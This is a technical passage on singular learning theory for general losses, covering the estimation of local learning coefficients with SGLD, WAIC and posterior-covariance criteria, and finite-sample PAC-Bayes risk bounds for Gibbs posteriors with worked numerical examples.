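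Two other estimators that Takio and Suzuki describe do not need L_n(w*). Watanabe's compares two temperatures:

(posterior mean of nL_n at β₁ − posterior mean at β₂) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Imai's estimator is β² times the posterior variance of nL_n, which measures how fast the average energy rises with temperature. Furman and Lau therefore identify λ with the specific heat of a physical system at low temperature. When m = 1 and noise is small, nβK approximately follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal λ, so comparing Imai's estimate with λ̂ is a useful check. Takio and Suzuki's estimator has lower bias and variance in their simulations, but it uses the log loss of the averaged predictive distribution, which is not defined for a general loss.

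The constant β₀ in β = β₀/log n largely cancels in λ̂ but not in WBIC, which contains the penalty λ log n/β₀. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, generated 200 points from each of two Gaussian clusters and used WBIC to choose the number of clusters. It selected two with β₀ = 1 and three with β₀ = 10, where the penalty is a tenth as large. With three clusters of 600 points, it selected three and four, respectively. In a reduced-rank regression with known λ = 6, the two-temperature estimator gave 6.33.

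### Sampling near one parameter

For a large network, exact posterior averages are out of reach. Lau and colleagues approximate them with samples that start at w*, and they multiply the posterior by exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2) to keep the samples nearby. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), moves the parameter at each step by

Δw = −(ε/2)·[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε · (standard normal noise),

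where L_B is the average loss on a random batch and ε is the step size. The gradient terms pull towards low loss and towards w*, while the noise spreads the samples out. For small ε, and if batch noise is negligible, the samples settle into the localized posterior. Each one costs about as much as an ordinary training step.

The strength γ involves a compromise. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC at (0, ½) is 1/2, but a chain that starts there can slide along the axis to the origin, where the LLC is 1/4. To prevent this, the width 1/√γ must be well below ½. A large γ, however, also hides flat directions. A direction in which the loss has second derivative H contributes

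½ · nβH/(nβH + γ)

instead of ½. The table gives λ̂ at nβ = 1,000 for the two simplest cases, without sampling noise.

| γ | K = w², λ = 0.5 | K = w⁴, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.046 |

Lau and colleagues recommend γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the sampling chains, whereas Elliott and colleagues use γ = 200 with nβ = 1,000 for regret. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localized estimator converges to the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. Rescaling the loss changes H, so measured LLCs are comparable only if nβ, γ and the units of the loss are the same.

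The step size ε also affects the estimate λ̂. In a quadratic direction, a finite ε makes the variance of the samples too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εnβH/4) when γ is small, and the chain diverges once εnβH reaches 4. With a small ε, the chain needs about 1/(εnβH) steps to spread out, and stopping earlier makes λ̂ too low. Lau and colleagues advise discarding all samples from before the loss levels off. They treat even a slow upward slope in the loss as a sign of significant underestimation.

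Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate of λ depends on nβ. It is the slope of −log Z(s) against log s at s = nβ, so it reflects how volume grows where K is about 1/(nβ). For example, K = 0.001w² + w⁴ is regular, so λ = 1/2, but the estimate is 0.26 at nβ = 1,000, where the quartic term dominates, and reaches 0.49 only at nβ = 100 million.

### When the variance condition fails

The earlier example with a target at the centre of curvature has K = a⁴/2 and λ = 1/4, but the noise moves the posterior away from a = 0. With n = one million, β = 1/log n ≈ 0.072 and ξ = 1, λ̂ is about 0.53 if w* is the empirical minimum. If w* is the true optimum, λ̂ is about −3.8, because typical posterior samples have a lower empirical loss than w*. The two-temperature and variance estimators also give values near ½. All these positive estimates describe the bell-shaped posterior around the empirical minimum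 rather than the population exponent of 1/4.

A smaller β can recover it. At parameters with K ≈ 1/(nβ), the noise in nβK_n is of order β^(1−κ/2)·n^((1−κ)/2), where κ is the exponent in the Bernstein condition. It stays bounded if β is at most of order

n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)).

This bound is n^(−1/3) for κ = 1/2 and n^(−1/2) for κ = 0. The standard choice 1/log n shrinks too slowly in both cases. In the centre-of-curvature example, when w* is the true optimum, β = 0.001 brings λ̂ down to 0.24. This calculation, like the earlier one for the noise term, is made for one parameter value at a time, so it is only a heuristic for large models.

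Calibrating intervals in the medical threshold problem leads to the same temperature. The centre of the posterior is off by about n^(−1/3), and β must shrink like n^(−1/3) for the posterior's width to match that error. The free energy penalty is then λ log(nβ), or (2/3)λ log n. Thus β changes the coefficient of log n if it depends on n, but λ stays the same.

Using fresh data also avoids the problem. If the sampler can draw new data at every step, for instance from a simulator, its average gradient is that of the population loss L. The chain then approximates the density proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) near w*, and the experimenter chooses nβ. Elliott and colleagues point out that the noise-free free energy formula holds at every local minimum without the variance condition, and that their estimator targets this version of the formula. The estimate still describes the shape of K, but it need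 not describe the posterior that n fixed samples would produce.

### Capped and noisy losses

Elliott and colleagues list three ways sampling can go wrong when the loss is regret. They tune γ, nβ and the step size together because fixing one problem can cause another.

If γ and the step size are small and nβ is high, the chain may spend much of its time at parameters with lower loss than w*. It is then training the model, and λ̂ can become negative. Lau and colleagues see the same problem with log-likelihoods when w* is not near a local minimum. This is a particular risk when the model is trained on one loss and λ̂ is estimated with another. For example, a policy trained on reward with a KL penalty may not be at a local minimum of regret alone.

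If γ and nβ are small and the step size is large, the chain can drift to parameters that perform no better than a generic policy. Cross-entropy discourages this drift because it has no upper limit, but regret in a bounded problem stops rising. If the maximum excess loss is B, the trade-off between regions means the posterior should favor generic parameters when nβB is below about λ log(nβ). For B = 1 and nβ = 1,000, the chain would leave a basin with an LLC above roughly 145 unless γ kept it there.

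Capping the loss at B also limits the estimate, since λ̂ cannot exceed nβB. For 0–1 loss with n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, the limit is 1,086, however many parameters the network has. Measuring an LLC of one million with this loss and β = 1/log n would take at least 16.6 million samples.

Finally, if γ is large and nβ is small, the chain stays so close to w* that noise hides the difference in loss. Multiplying by nβ then magnifies any error in the two averages. Suppose the regret of one episode has a standard deviation of 0.3 and nβ = 1,000. Estimating the loss at w* from a single batch of 4,800 episodes then adds an error of about 4.3 to λ̂. Averaging over thousands of steps reduces the corresponding error for the chain, but not the error at w*. Elliott and colleagues run five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step. They use one more chain than is standard in supervised learning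 because the chain averages vary more for regret.

### Measurements on trained networks

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which are singular and multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated 54 to 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They ran 10,000 to 50,000 SGLD steps per network and kept the last tenth of the steps. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes, including when w* came from training instead of being the true parameter.

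Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. On a small ReLU network with 100 to 100,000 training samples, the two gave nearly identical estimates. In both studies, a network of the same architecture generated the targets without added noise. The loss difference relative to the true parameter can therefore never be negative, so these experiments don't test the variance condition. The results are good evidence that SGLD can sample large singular models, but they don't test the estimator on losses with noisy or conflicting targets.

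Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs with cross-entropy loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy, over five random seeds per setting. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so the LLC estimate could distinguish networks that the training loss could not.

The absolute values from this experiment are harder to interpret. The minimum of the cross-entropy may lie at infinity, as in the earlier logistic example, so w* may not be a minimum. The chains were also short. With 50,000 images, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, a quadratic direction with H = 1 contributes about 0.47 to the estimate, one with H = 0.1 about 0.12, and one with H = 0.01 about 0.01, although each would contribute ½ in the limit. Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between networks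 measured in the same way, and they say it is unclear whether the variance condition holds for real data.

Cullen and colleagues used squared error to estimate LLCs while their networks learned modular addition. They report that the estimates track the onset of generalization and vary with the severity of grokking. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC for regret in a small gridworld and found that the estimate rises when regret drops. They propose the reinforcement learning of language models as a future application.

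## Prediction error when the loss defines no predictive distribution

For a log-likelihood at β = 1, λ/n is also the expected excess loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution. A general loss may not define a predictive distribution. In that case, whether λ/n still describes a prediction error depends on how one uses the posterior to predict.

### Three losses on a new sample

Let ⟨·⟩ denote an average over the Gibbs posterior, and suppose that the loss compares a prediction h_w(x) with a target y, so that ℓ(z, w) = ψ(y, h_w(x)). On a new sample one can compute:

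- the Gibbs loss ⟨ℓ(z, w)⟩, which is the average loss of a single parameter drawn from the posterior;
- the mixture loss −log⟨exp(−ℓ(z, w))⟩;
- the averaged-prediction loss ψ(y, ⟨h_w(x)⟩), which scores the average of all the predictions.

If ℓ is the log loss and h_w(x) is a probability distribution over outcomes, the mixture loss equals the averaged-prediction loss. For other losses, they generally differ.

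By Jensen's inequality, the mixture loss never exceeds the Gibbs loss, and neither does the averaged-prediction loss if ψ is convex in the prediction. Squared error, absolute error, and the hinge and logistic losses of a score all meet this condition. The 0–1 loss does not. Its natural average is a majority vote, whose loss can be higher or lower than the Gibbs loss. If 60% of the posterior misclassifies a sample, the Gibbs loss is 0.6 and the vote's loss is 1, but if 40% misclassifies it, the losses are 0.4 and 0.

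The mixture loss is not a prediction error in general, because there may be no prediction whose loss equals it. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yw), the sum of exp(−ℓ) over the two labels is 0.74 at w = 0 and 1.14 at w = 1, so no constant factor turns these values into probabilities. For squared error, exp(−(y − θ)²) is a constant times a normal density with variance ½, so the mixture loss scores a density for y, whereas a user of squared error wants to predict a single number. The mixture loss also depends on the units of the loss, since doubling ℓ does not double −log⟨exp(−ℓ)⟩.

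### Watanabe's formulas without a likelihood

Watanabe's paper on learning curves gives the expected values of two of these losses, up to errors smaller than 1/n:

Gibbs loss: L(w₀) + (λ/β + ν)/n

mixture loss: L(w₀) + ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n

Here ν is the singular fluctuation, and at β = 1 it cancels from the mixture loss. Watanabe derives both formulas from a generating function, which after subtracting its value at zero is

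A(α) = E[−log⟨exp(−αf(z, w))⟩],

where E averages over the training samples and the new sample z. The number α is the weight of the new sample. Its weight is zero while it is outside the training set, and β once it has joined. The slope of A at α = 0 is therefore the excess Gibbs loss on new data, and the slope at α = β is the excess Gibbs loss on training data. The value A(1) is the excess mixture loss, and −A″(0) is the average posterior variance of a new sample's loss.

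The last step of the free energy proof supplies the slope at zero. In the resolved coordinates, K = t/n, and the posterior density is proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−βt + β√t·ξ(u)). Integrating by parts in t gives

⟨t⟩ = λ/β + ½⟨√t·ξ⟩.

Define ν as half the mean of ⟨√t·ξ⟩ over data sets. Then the excess Gibbs loss is (λ/β + ν)/n. Because ξ is Gaussian, a second integration by parts shows that 2ν is also nβ times the average posterior variance of a sample's loss, so A″(0) = −2ν/(βn). If the third derivative of A is negligible, a Taylor expansion gives

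A(α) ≈ [α(λ/β + ν) − α²ν/β]/n,

and setting α = 1 gives the formula for the mixture loss.

As in the free energy proof, Watanabe uses the normalization of the probabilities only to establish the variance condition. The same formulas therefore hold for a general loss that satisfies the variance condition and the analyticity and moment assumptions.

Setting α = β gives A(β) ≈ λ/n for every β, because the terms in ν cancel. One more sample increases the free energy by βL(w₀) + A(β) in expectation. Dividing this increase by β puts it in the units of the loss and gives the expected value of the tempered mixture loss −(1/β) log⟨exp(−βℓ(z, w))⟩, which is approximately L(w₀) + λ/(βn). For a general loss, λ/n therefore still describes how fast the free energy grows beyond βL(w₀), but it need not be the error of any prediction.

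The integration by parts also relates test loss to training loss on a single data set. The excess Gibbs loss is ⟨t⟩/n on new data and ⟨t − √t·ξ⟩/n on the training data, measured from L_n(w₀). Their sum is 2λ/(βn), with no random term at this order, so when the excess training loss is unusually low, the excess test loss is unusually high by the same amount. For likelihoods at β = 1, Watanabe proves similarly that the excess mixture loss and the leave-one-out cross-validation error sum to 2λ/n.

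### What the singular fluctuation measures

In the regular case, λ = d/2 measures the effect of the posterior's spread on the Gibbs loss, and ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2 measures the effect of variation in the posterior's centre between data sets. The posterior has covariance J⁻¹/(nβ) around its centre, where J is the Hessian of L at w₀, and this spread adds d/(2βn) = λ/(βn) to the Gibbs loss. The centre is at the empirical minimum. It varies between data sets with covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n, where I is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient, and this variation adds tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n) = ν/n.

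The displacement of the centre lowers the training loss by ν/n, so the expected gap between test and training loss is 2ν/n. Watanabe identifies 2ν = tr(IJ⁻¹) with the penalty in Takeuchi's information criterion for misspecified likelihoods. He also mentions the network information criterion, which extends that penalty to arbitrary losses in regular models. Both criteria require inverting J, which is impossible in a singular model, but ν is still well defined there.

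For a correct likelihood, I = J. The reason is that ∫ p(z | w) dz = 1 for every w, and differentiating this identity twice at the true parameter shows that the mean Hessian of −log p equals the mean product of gradients. A general loss has no such identity. Multiplying it by s multiplies J by s and I by s², so ν grows by a factor of s while λ stays the same. Noise also affects the two matrices differently. For estimating a mean from data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

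| Loss | I | J | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4σ² | 2 | σ² |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.80/σ | 0.63σ |

In both rows λ = ½, and ν does not depend on β.

In singular models, ν can depend on β. Suppose a model predicts w²x when the true function is zero, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Then λ = ¼. Because w² cannot be negative, the posterior can fit the noise in only one direction. Evaluating ½E⟨√t·ξ⟩ gives ν ≈ 0.14 in the limit of small β and ν = 0.25 in the limit of large β, so a value of ν measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

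For any loss and any n, the expected gap between test and training loss equals the symmetrized KL information between the training data and the sampled parameter, divided by nβ. This information is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals. Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023) restate this result in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*.

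When Watanabe's formulas hold, the gap is asymptotically 2ν/n, so this information tends to 2βν. For a correct regular likelihood at β = 1, the limit is d, which agrees with the penalty of d/n that Chen and colleagues obtain. The identity holds even without the variance condition. In the earlier example with a target at the centre of curvature, the gap is of order n^(−2/3), so the information grows like n^(1/3).

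### Squared error for a mean

Let y have mean 0 and variance σ², let the loss be (y − θ)², and take a flat prior on θ. From the table, λ = ½ and ν = σ², so the formula for the excess Gibbs loss gives

(1/(2β) + σ²)/n.

The posterior is proportional to exp(−nβ(θ − ȳ)²), where ȳ is the sample mean, so it is normal with mean ȳ and variance 1/(2nβ). The excess loss is K(θ) = θ², and its posterior average is ȳ² + 1/(2nβ). Since ȳ² has mean σ²/n, the formula is exact here. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, only to have finite variance.

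The averaged prediction is ȳ, with an excess loss of σ²/n at every β. For the mixture loss, integrating exp(−(y − θ)²) against the posterior gives

½ log(1 + 1/(nβ)) + (y − ȳ)²/(1 + 1/(nβ)),

whose mean exceeds σ² by (1/(2β) + σ² − σ²/β)/n to leading order, as Watanabe's formula predicts. The next table multiplies each excess loss by n, for σ² = 4.

| β | Gibbs | Mixture | Tempered mixture | Averaged prediction |
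|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 8 | −24 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 4 |

At β = 1 the excess mixture loss has the Bayesian value λ/n = 0.5/n, but the excess error of the actual forecast ȳ is eight times as large. At β = 1/8 the mixture loss is lower than the loss of the best parameter. This happens because exp(−(y − θ)²) corresponds to a normal density with variance ½, which is far too narrow for data with variance 4. Averaging over the posterior widens the density and so improves it, but does not improve the point forecast.

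The tempered mixture loss agrees with the averaged prediction only at β = 1/8. At this value, exp(−β(y − θ)²) is proportional to a normal density with variance 4, which is the correct likelihood if the noise is Gaussian.

### When λ does bound the error of the averaged prediction

The same agreement holds in singular regression models. Suppose that the model contains the true regression function and that the noise has mean zero and variance σ² at every input. For squared error, the Gibbs loss exceeds the averaged-prediction loss by exactly the posterior variance of the prediction. The posterior variance of a sample's loss is on average about 4σ² times this variance, and it also equals 2ν/(βn). Therefore the averaged prediction has an expected excess loss of

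[λ/β + ν − ν/(2βσ²)]/n.

At β = 1/(2σ²) the terms in ν cancel, leaving an error of 2σ²λ/n. For the model that predicts w²x, with λ = ¼, this is σ²/(2n), half the error of a regular one-parameter model. Correspondingly, Watanabe notes that for a neural network with Gaussian noise of known variance, the suitably scaled squared error of the averaged prediction asymptotically equals the excess mixture loss. At any other β, the error depends on ν as well as λ.

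A more general bound holds when exp(−βψ(y, h)) is concave in the prediction h, a stronger requirement than convexity of ψ. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction is then no greater than the tempered mixture loss, so the averaged prediction's expected excess loss is at most λ/(βn), up to smaller terms. For squared error with |y − h| ≤ B, the requirement holds if β ≤ 1/(2B²). If y is +2 or −2 with equal probability and the predictions are close to zero, B is close to 2 and the bound is close to 4/n, which is the true value. Absolute error does not satisfy the requirement for any β, because exp(−β|y − h|) is convex on either side of its peak, so only the weaker bound by the Gibbs loss is available.

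These results describe a fixed model as n grows, unlike the finite-sample bounds of Wang and Yang. If the number of parameters grows with n, free energy and prediction error can rank models differently. Chen and colleagues study random feature models, which are networks with random earlier weights and a trained last layer. As these models grow, test error shows double descent, falling a second time once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. The marginal likelihood does not show this pattern, and the results depend strongly on the prior.

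### Estimating the Gibbs loss from training data

The expected gap between test and training Gibbs loss is β times the posterior variance of a sample's loss, so one can estimate test loss without new data. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) does this by adding to the training loss β times the average of this variance over the training samples. Watanabe gives one version for the mixture loss and another for the Gibbs loss. The Gibbs version is the useful one for a general loss because it estimates the performance of a parameter one could deploy.

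The loss used for evaluation may also differ from the loss in the posterior. For this case, Iba and Yano (2022), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*, replace the variance with a covariance. If e(z, w) is the evaluation loss, their criterion for its posterior average is

PCIC = (1/n) Σ [⟨e(z_i, w)⟩ + β·Cov(e(z_i, w), ℓ(z_i, w))],

where Cov is the covariance under the posterior. With e = ℓ it reduces to the Gibbs version of WAIC.

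The covariance comes from an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation. Reducing the weight of sample i in the posterior from one to zero removes it from the training set. The derivative of ⟨e(z_i, w)⟩ with respect to this weight is −β times the covariance, so a first-order expansion gives the correction in the formula. One set of posterior samples is enough to compute the correction. In the mean example with σ² = 4, β = 1/8 and n = 100, the expected training loss is 4.00, the expected criterion is 4.0796, and the expected test loss is 4.08.

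Iba and Yano's theorem assumes that removing one sample has a negligible effect on the expected test loss, that the next term of the expansion is negligible, and that an integrability condition permits differentiation under the integral. Under these assumptions, the bias is small relative to the expected test loss. Iba and Yano describe this loss as usually of order 1/n, which is the order of an excess loss, whereas a total loss with a positive minimum stays of order one. For a total loss, the theorem is therefore too weak to justify a correction of order 1/n. Subtracting e(z, w₀) from the evaluation loss fixes this, because it leaves the covariance unchanged.

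The conditions do not require a regular model, but for singular models Iba and Yano support them only by citing Watanabe's result for log-likelihoods. If e = ℓ and the variance condition holds, the generating-function argument extends the result to singular models with general losses. If e differs from ℓ, parameters that are equally good under ℓ may differ under e even for large n. The next term of the expansion can then be as large as the covariance correction, so one would have to check that term for the model in question.

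Iba and Yano also propose a version that evaluates the loss at the posterior mean of the parameters, which is risky in a singular model. If the best prediction is x/2 and the model predicts w₁w₂x, the optimal parameters form two curves symmetric about the origin. With a symmetric prior, the posterior mean is (0, 0), which predicts zero. Averaging the predictions instead gives approximately x/2.

One of their applications is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. A common method publishes a single draw from a Gibbs posterior, and the Gibbs loss is the expected loss of such a draw. Iba and Yano fitted logistic regressions to 50 training samples from data on forged and genuine banknotes, and to 50 from census data on incomes. Their criterion estimated the test error well for the Brier loss, the misclassification loss and the spherical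 loss (another score for probability forecasts). Importance-sampling cross-validation, which reweights posterior samples to approximate leaving out an observation, performed about as well.

The two methods differed in bias in a linear regression with 50 observations, one of which had an input, R, that could lie far from the others. For squared error, cross-validation by reweighting had the larger bias once R reached 4. For absolute error divided by the noise scale, it had the larger bias at every tested value of R.

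The misclassification result doesn't show that the criterion works for a posterior built from the 0–1 loss, because the posterior in that experiment used the smooth logistic loss. In the earlier threshold problems with 0–1 loss, only a few samples lie within the width of the posterior, and leaving out one of them changes the posterior substantially. If a fraction a of the posterior misclassifies such a sample, leaving it out changes the fraction to

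a·e^β / (1 − a + a·e^β),

while the criterion uses a + βa(1 − a). For β = 1 and a = 0.1 these are 0.23 and 0.19. More data does not remove the discrepancy, since the posterior narrows as fast as the samples become denser, but the exact expression is just as easy to compute.

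## Finite-sample risk bounds for Gibbs posteriors

Watanabe's formulas for the Gibbs loss describe the limit of large n. They do not show how large n must be, or how often a data set gives a much worse result than average. For a class of general losses, Wang and Yang prove a bound on the posterior average of the excess loss that holds at any sample size with a stated probability. The leading term of the bound contains λ.

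### From a union bound to PAC-Bayes

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and C. For one parameter chosen independently of the data, the empirical loss is close to the population loss with high probability. If we use the data to choose among M parameters, the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. This adds a log M term to the error bound, which is infinite for a continuum of parameters.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace log M with a KL divergence from the prior. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves a version due to Olivier Catoni. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution ρ over parameters satisfies

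(average of L under ρ) ≤ (average of L_n under ρ) + βC²/8 + [KL(ρ ‖ φ) + log(1/δ)]/(nβ).

If the prior is uniform over M parameters and ρ picks one of them, the divergence is log M, as before. A ρ that spreads over many good parameters has a smaller divergence.

The Gibbs posterior minimizes the sum of the terms that depend on ρ. The minimum is F_n/(nβ), so a low free energy guarantees a low population loss. This guarantee is weak at a fixed β because βC²/8 does not shrink with n. Balancing the terms requires a β of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, and leaves an error of the same order. A faster rate requires some control of the variance of f.

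### The moment condition

Wang and Yang assume that there are constants V and b such that

E[exp(s(f(z, w) − K(w)))] ≤ exp(s²·V·K(w)/2)

for every parameter w and every s between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b). (V is a number here, unrelated to the volume V(ε).) For small s, the two sides are about 1 + s²Var(f)/2 and 1 + s²VK/2, so the assumption implies that the variance of f is at most V·K(w). The variance condition follows, with a constant c just above V near the optimum.

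For bounded losses the converse also holds. If |f| ≤ M and E[f²] ≤ cK(w) for all w, Bernstein's inequality gives the moment condition with V = 2c and 1/(2b) = 3/(4M). For unbounded losses the moment condition is stronger than the bound on E[f²], and it fails in the earlier example of squared error with power-law noise.

### The theorem and its proof

Let 0 < β < min(2/V, 1/(2b)), and let ⟨K⟩ be the average of K(w) under the Gibbs posterior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

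⟨K⟩ ≤ 2/((1 − βV/2)βn) · [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀],

where C₀ depends on the model, the prior, V and β, but not on n. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the bound also covers the averaged prediction.

The proof uses the moment condition twice, once for each sign of s. With s = −β it gives

E[exp(−βf)] ≤ exp(−(1 − βV/2)βK).

The samples are independent, so the n-th power of this inequality controls exp(−nβK_n(w)) at each w. Averaging over the prior preserves the inequality, and a standard identity for KL divergences turns the prior average into a statement about every ρ at once, including those that depend on the data. For the Gibbs posterior, the result is

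(1 − βV/2)βn⟨K⟩ ≤ βn⟨K_n⟩ + KL(Π_n ‖ φ) + log(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The right-hand side still contains the empirical loss, whose free energy would require Watanabe's asymptotic analysis. But the Gibbs posterior minimizes the first two terms, so the inequality remains true if any other ρ replaces it there. Wang and Yang choose one that does not depend on the data, with density proportional to φ(w) exp(−(1 + βV/2)βnK(w)/2). The moment condition with s = +β bounds the average of K_n under this ρ by its average of K. Everything random has now gone, and the sum of the remaining terms is

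−2 log ∫ exp(−(1 + βV/2)βnK(w)/2) φ(w) dw + 2 log(2/δ).

This is the noise-free integral, and the volume law gives its growth.

The argument needs an exponential moment at each parameter separately, but it does not need L_n to be close to L at all parameters simultaneously. The divergence from the prior accounts for the posterior's dependence on the data. Like the earlier high-temperature proof of the free energy formula, the argument requires no derivatives of the loss. The version with the integral holds at every n and does not require K to be analytic.

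### How tight the bound is

We can compare the bound with the exact expected excess loss in the earlier problem of estimating a mean with squared error. Here the data y are normal with variance 4, and a uniform prior on [−1, 1] replaces the flat prior on θ. Then f − K = −2θy, so the moment condition holds for every s with V = 16. The theorem allows β below 1/8, and β = 1/16 minimizes the factor in front of the bracket. At this β, the exact expected excess loss is 12/n, apart from a negligible effect of the prior's edges.

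| Quantity, multiplied by n | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected excess loss | 12 | 12 |
| Exact 95th percentile over data sets | 23 | 23 |
| Wang and Yang's bound, integral version, δ = 0.05 | 441 | 588 |
| Bound on the expectation, from one inequality | 107 | 181 |
| The same bound with a localized prior | 44 | 44 |

The bound is about 19 times the 95th percentile at the smaller sample size and 25 times at the larger one. The ratio grows because the bound contains λ log n/n, whereas the excess Gibbs loss is asymptotically (λ/β + ν)/n. Such an upper bound cannot show that one model predicts better than another, because the model with the smaller bound may have the larger loss.

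Part of the gap comes from the second use of the moment condition. If ρ doesn't depend on the data, the average of K_n under ρ has an expected value equal to the average of K under ρ. Bounding the expectation of ⟨K⟩ over data sets therefore doesn't require that step, and the leading factor falls from 2 to 1. Wang and Yang quote an earlier theorem of Alquier's for bounded losses, which bounds the expected excess loss by a minimum over ρ. Inserting a population version of the Gibbs posterior into that theorem already gives a bound proportional to λ log n/n. The 2026 theorem adds the explicit connection with λ, a guarantee in probability and an extension to unbounded losses with light tails.

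The logarithm comes from comparing the posterior with a prior that spreads over the whole parameter space. Alquier describes a remedy by Catoni called localization, which replaces φ in the analysis with a prior proportional to φ(w) exp(−sK(w)). This prior favours parameters with small K(w). Nobody can compute it, but the proof may use it because it does not depend on the data.

Applied here, localization replaces −log Z(βn) in the bound on the expectation with log Z(s) − log Z(βn), where Z(s) is the integral of exp(−sK) against φ. It also adds s⟨K⟩ to the right-hand side, which one can move to the left. Let a = 1 − βV/2 and s = aβn/2. Both logarithms contain λ log n, which cancels, and the expected excess loss is at most about

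2λ log(2/a)/(aβn).

In the example this is 44/n, which is less than four times the true value at both sample sizes. So a finite-sample bound based on λ can have the correct order 1/n, at least in expectation, but the published theorem has an extra factor of log n.

### The limit on β

The upper limit on β depends on V, which depends on the unknown distribution of the data. For a realizable log-likelihood, V is at least 2, so β must be below 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the ordinary Bayesian posterior, where β = 1, and neither does the high-temperature proof.

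For squared error, Wang and Yang assume that all predictions lie between −B and B and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². They prove the moment condition with V = 32B² + 4σ² and 1/(2b) equal to the smaller of 3/(16B²) and 1/(2σ²). For B = σ = 1, V is 36 and β must stay below 0.056. If the noise is normal, the correct likelihood corresponds to β = 0.5, which is nine times this limit.

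The best β for the bound is 1/V, which makes the factor in front of the bracket 4V/n. With V = 36, λ = 10 and n = 10,000, the λ log n term alone adds 1.3 to the bound. A predictor that always predicts zero has an excess loss of at most 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case.

The upper limit on β comes from the proof, and the posterior may perform well above it. In the mean example, raising β from 1/16 to 1 reduces the expected excess loss from 12/n to 4.5/n, although the theorem covers β only up to 1/8.

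Wang and Yang's argument for the logistic case has a gap. They assume that the probability of a positive label always lies between τ and 1 − τ, and obtain V = 8/(τ(1 − τ)). Their proof establishes the condition with this V only for predictors close to the best one, but the theorem needs it wherever the posterior has mass. Restricting the final integral to a neighbourhood is valid because it only raises the bound, but this doesn't close the gap, since the first inequality in the proof still averages over the whole parameter space.

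The argument from probabilities that sum to one closes the gap, because it gave E[f²] ≤ 11.1·K(w) everywhere for logits between −5 and 5. The converse for bounded losses then yields V = 22.2 and allows β up to 0.075. This V is also smaller than the one from the local formula, which, with τ = 0.0067 to match logits of 5, gives V ≈ 1,200 and allows β only up to about 0.0017.

Syring and Martin (2020), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, had already derived the same limit on β, min(2/V, 1/(2b)), for losses with light tails. They note that the constant in such conditions is rarely known in practice, and suggest letting β tend slowly to zero so that it eventually falls below any limit. With V = 36, for example, the schedule β = 1/log n falls below the limit only at about 66 million samples. They also allow β to be estimated from the data, provided that with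 high probability it lies between half of a suitable fixed sequence and the sequence itself.

### Rates of concentration

Syring and Martin ask a different question from Wang and Yang, namely how fast the posterior concentrates. If one measures distance by excess loss, the posterior concentrates at rate ε_n when the probability it gives to parameters with K(w) > Mε_n tends to zero for some constant M. Their main theorem has two conditions:

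- Outside small neighbourhoods of the optimum, E[exp(−βf)] is at most exp(−c′βK(w)) for some c′ > 0.
- The prior gives a probability of at least exp(−C′nε_n) to the parameters for which both K and the variance of f are at most ε_n.

The first condition restricts only large negative values of f, so it is weaker than the two-sided moment condition. Where the variance is at most a multiple of K, the volume law makes the prior probability in the second condition roughly ε_n^λ. The second condition then holds with ε_n = (log n)/n for every λ, so the learning coefficient affects the constant M but not the rate.

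A second theorem by Syring and Martin removes the logarithm in finite-dimensional problems. It measures distance between parameters and assumes that the loss separates every distant parameter from the optimum. A singular model with a curve of optimal parameters violates this assumption.

They also warn that the check loss of quantile regression generally fails the Bernstein condition on an unbounded parameter space. The variance of f is at most a multiple of K near the optimum, but it grows like K² far away. Wang and Yang assume a compact parameter space, on which K² is at most a multiple of K, and this removes the problem far from the optimum. The behaviour near the optimum still depends on the data distribution.

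### Matrix completion

The most detailed application in Wang and Yang is matrix completion, the problem of recovering a large matrix from a sample of its entries. Recommender systems do this to predict how each user would rate each item. The true matrix has d₁ rows, d₂ columns and rank r. The model is the product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, with H larger than r. Each observation is a randomly chosen entry plus noise, and the loss is squared error, so K is the mean squared error over all entries.

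The derivation follows one that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 for reduced-rank regression. It resolves K by repeated changes of coordinates, each of which peels off one of the H − r surplus columns. The result is

λ = ½ · min over t of [r(d₁ + d₂ − r) + t(d₁ − r) + (H − r − t)(d₂ − r − t)],

where t runs from 0 to H − r, and m is the number of values of t that attain the minimum.

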